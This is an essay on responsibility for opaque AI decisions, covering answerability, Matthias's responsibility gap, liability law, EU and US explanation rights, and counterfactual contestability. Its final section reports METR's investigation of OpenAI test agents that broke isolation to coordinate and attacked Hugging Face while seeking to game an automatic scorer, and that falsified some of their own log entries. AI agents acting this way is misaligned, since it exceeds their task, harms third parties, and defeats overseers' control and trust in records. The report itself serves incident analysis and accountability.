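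Philosophers disagree about what answerability requires. Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, a person is responsible for whatever reflects her judgments about reasons, because only then does it make sense to ask her to justify it. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can be asking for a cause, but not for a justification. Smith doesn't require the person to have thought about her reasons consciously or to remember them, but she reads Shoemaker as requiring awareness of them. In one of his examples, a mother judges her son, a serial killer, to be worthless but can't stop caring for him. Shoemaker thinks her love reflects on her, although she can't answer for it. Smith suspects that the mother does have a reason for her love, the years they spent together,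 but sees no way to settle the disagreement.

The dispute matters when a loan officer is unaware of one of his own reasons. He might take neat handwriting as a sign of a careful borrower without ever noticing that he does. Smith would let the tiler demand that he defend this reason, while on the stricter view he can't answer for a reason he isn't aware of. If her file instead looked worse because it followed three excellent ones, he is still answerable for the refusal. But he isn't answerable for the influence of the files' order on either view, since he never took that order as a reason.

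Asking the two-weight neuron to justify its 0.9 is like asking someone to justify her height. But the people at the bank judged the network good enough to decide on loans and chose the cut-off. The tiler can ask them to defend both decisions, and they can do so without reading the weights.

### The lift that kept an executive waiting

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody can rightly be held responsible. His argument has three main steps:

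1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives in light of them.
2. Nobody has this control over some of the actions of a machine that learns as it operates.
3. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

He adds that society won't give up such machines, so the gap will grow. In one of his examples, a lift system in an office tower keeps adjusting itself to the traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. In another example, a robot pet learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a child.

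The second step conflates opacity with unpredictability. The lift's manufacturer couldn't predict the delay even if an engineer could read every setting, because next month's traffic will change the settings. The bank's network is harder to read, but it no longer changes, and the bank sees its output before sending the letter. So the argument applies less to the bank than to the lift.

People are opaque too. Matthias remarks in a footnote that people can't look into one another's heads, so they use examinations and tests instead. If opacity were enough to remove responsibility, an employer could never be responsible for what her staff do.

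The first step depends on how much someone has to know to be responsible. Philosophers call this the epistemic condition of responsibility, the subject of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. Matthias argues that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't help to settle responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. But people often have to answer for risks they know only as rates. If each of 1,000 lifts strands someone once in ten years, the manufacturer should expect about 100 such delays a year, without knowing where. It could add a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, or at least warn its customers. If it does neither, the executive has a fair complaint. Matthias partly accepts this, since he allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling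 such lifts without a proper warning.

If the robot's manufacturer instead took every reasonable precaution and the child was still hurt, perhaps nobody is to blame. But Matthias says that society also blames nobody, and shares the cost, when a technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars. Learning machines may make such cases more common, but they don't seem to create a new kind of case.

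### Dogs, bus drivers and a chatbot

The law has long made people pay for harm done by minds they can't inspect. Under the French Civil Code, an animal's owner is liable for the damage it does, even if it has escaped. An older common-law rule, which some American states still follow, makes a dog's owner pay for a bite if he had reason to know, for example from its past behavior, that the dog was dangerous. He is liable even if he doesn't know how the dog decides whom to bite.

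Employers must pay for harm their staff cause at work, sometimes even when the staff were disobeying orders. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned it. The company had to pay even though it had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses.

Courts can treat software in a similar way. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a man about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars, although the airline had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

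These rules answer Matthias on who pays, but the comparison has limits. The bus company paid because its driver did something wrong. A network can't be careless, so a court that copied this rule would have to decide what counts as a wrong by a machine, perhaps an output that would be careless if it came from a person. The rules on animals avoid this problem, but they mostly cover injuries and damaged property. The tiler has suffered neither, and banks don't generally owe anyone a loan, so she will probably get nothing for her lost contract unless the bank broke some other rule, such as the ban on discrimination.

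Compensation doesn't settle who was at fault. The injured child's parents may receive it and still want to know whether somebody did wrong. Matthias deliberately discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. The law can settle who pays by naming someone in advance, but it can't make that person blameworthy if they did nothing wrong.

### What the law makes a company disclose

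Some laws also entitle people to an explanation. The table shows how four of them stand in December 2026.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | In force | Causes |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | Uncertain, because of a postponement | Mainly causes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that go on sale after 9 December | Neither causes nor a justification |
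| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In force | Causes |

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case (C-203/22) that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, in terms she can follow, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

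This requires the company to say what caused its assessment. The company can't substitute good reasons that played no part in it, but it doesn't have to show that its criteria were fair. The regulation also lets people contest such decisions, and the court treated the explanation as a way to help them do so. Once the woman knows the causes, she can argue about whether they justify the decision.

If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* (de Laat, 2018) similarly proposes that only oversight bodies should have full access. De Laat thinks that publishing everything would expose private data, help people game the system and take away companies' competitive edge, while adding little accountability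 because most people couldn't understand it.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Whoever uses the system must provide the explanation, so the tiler would ask the bank rather than the network's developer. The bank could probably comply by describing the network's role and naming the factors that mattered most, without justifying their use.

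Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had come into force and delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay may not cover it directly. But the article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and an applicant who relied on it in December 2026 could expect a dispute about whether that classification applies yet.

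**American credit law.** An American lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. Price's letter would therefore break the rule by leaving out race, while Ellis's identical letter would comply.

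The commentary describes an acceptable way for a lender that uses a scoring system to find the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. At a bank that uses the two-weight neuron, everyone who passes has 0.8 for income and 0.9 for debt. The tiler falls 0.9 short on debt and not at all on income, so her letter should mention her debts. The roofer's letter should mention both factors. This method is easy to apply when a score is a sum of points. With a large network, the reasons in the letter may depend on which explanation method the lender chooses.

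**Product liability.** The new directive treats software as a product and provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for refused loans. If the robot pet went on sale in 2027 and hurt the child, the family would normally have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which could be impossible with an opaque system. Under the directive, if the family's claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. Even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

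The manufacturer may thus have to pay even if nobody ever finds out why the robot galloped. It can't easily use the robot's learning as an excuse either, because the directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. In a defence close to Matthias's argument, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may limit this defence.

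### Contesting a refusal

The Court of Justice suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask how much such explanations help someone contest a decision. They define contestability as providing information that gives a person grounds to demand that a decision be revoked, or at least reviewed. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

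Contesting a decision is different from finding out how to get a better one next time. If the bank tells the tiler to pay off her debts, it assumes that the refusal was correct. If she contests the refusal, she assumes that something went wrong, and the bank may prefer her not to find it. To plan her next application, she needs to know about things she can change, but a complaint of discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as her race or sex.

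Counterfactuals work best for such complaints. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. An employer that reports only the smallest change might mention only the experience. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even if that change is larger, because his race should have made no difference.

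But somebody has to find the right counterfactual. A rejected woman who isn't white might have been accepted only if she were a white man, and testing one feature at a time would miss this. Even if each feature has only one alternative, two features give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1). An employer that chooses which result to disclose can easily choose a harmless one, such as "You would have got the job with a PhD", which may be true but useless to the applicant.

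Counterfactuals help less when a model is accurate in general but wrong about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would change if he ate meat. Vegan diets are often low in iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't fit him if he knows a good deal of medicine. A review is the right thing for him to ask for because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the model's prediction might be right even though the pattern behind it doesn't apply to him.

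Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank happened to tell her what ratio would have been enough, she could see that hers was already lower and discover the error. It would be simpler for the bank to show her its records and ask whether they are correct.

Huang and Grote propose letting people question the model themselves several times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. An applicant knows things about herself that the bank doesn't, and she can test her own suspicions. The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. An applicant with twenty questions couldn't test 1,023 combinations, but an auditor with full access could. The two arrangements therefore seem to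 complement each other, with auditors looking for hidden patterns and applicants raising facts about their own cases. Huang and Grote leave open whether the benefits would justify the cost, but they point out that relying only on institutions would leave the people affected with no way to act for themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to this and had good reason to ask why it happened.

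OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95% of the agents, so nobody could question it about their actions, not even the company's own researchers. But OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to the agents' records for six days. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. The records consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the investigators' findings.

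The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass those tasks anyway. The investigators had an AI model tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

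This is fairly good evidence that the scorer mattered to most of these agents, but weaker evidence that it was their main motive. The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, to read the transcripts. It made mistakes and often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

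The records also had faults. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents themselves had falsified, apparently as small tests, and more skilful falsification might have escaped notice. Even a complete record would include only the reasons the agents wrote down, and language models often omit things that influenced them. Without the model, METR couldn't run a direct test, which would have been to tell the same agents in advance how the scorer worked and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face.

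The records also could not show why training had produced agents that would act on such a motive. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why so many joined in, but this question was outside the investigation's agreed scope. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR wants fuller investigations after such incidents, which would include checking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and could take weeks or months.

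OpenAI had to answer for the attack, whatever the agents' motives were. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but went ahead, and at least one declined to join because it considered the attack malicious. If Smith's account applies to such systems, it might make sense to ask them for their reasons. But the agents couldn't compensate Hugging Face or change how OpenAI runs its tests.

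Matthias's argument does little to excuse OpenAI. Agents had already gained unauthorised control of one of its internal systems in late June. OpenAI investigated in early July, paused a number of tests, replaced the system with a fresh copy, and approved a restart on 7 July. It may not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face, but like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone, it had reason to expect trouble of that general kind.

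Whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable depends on what people there knew and decided before the restart. Investigators could judge that from emails and interviews, without understanding the model's weights. METR didn't try, because its agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards. OpenAI had set the dates the investigation covered, supplied the records and kept the right to remove confidential information from the published report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise.
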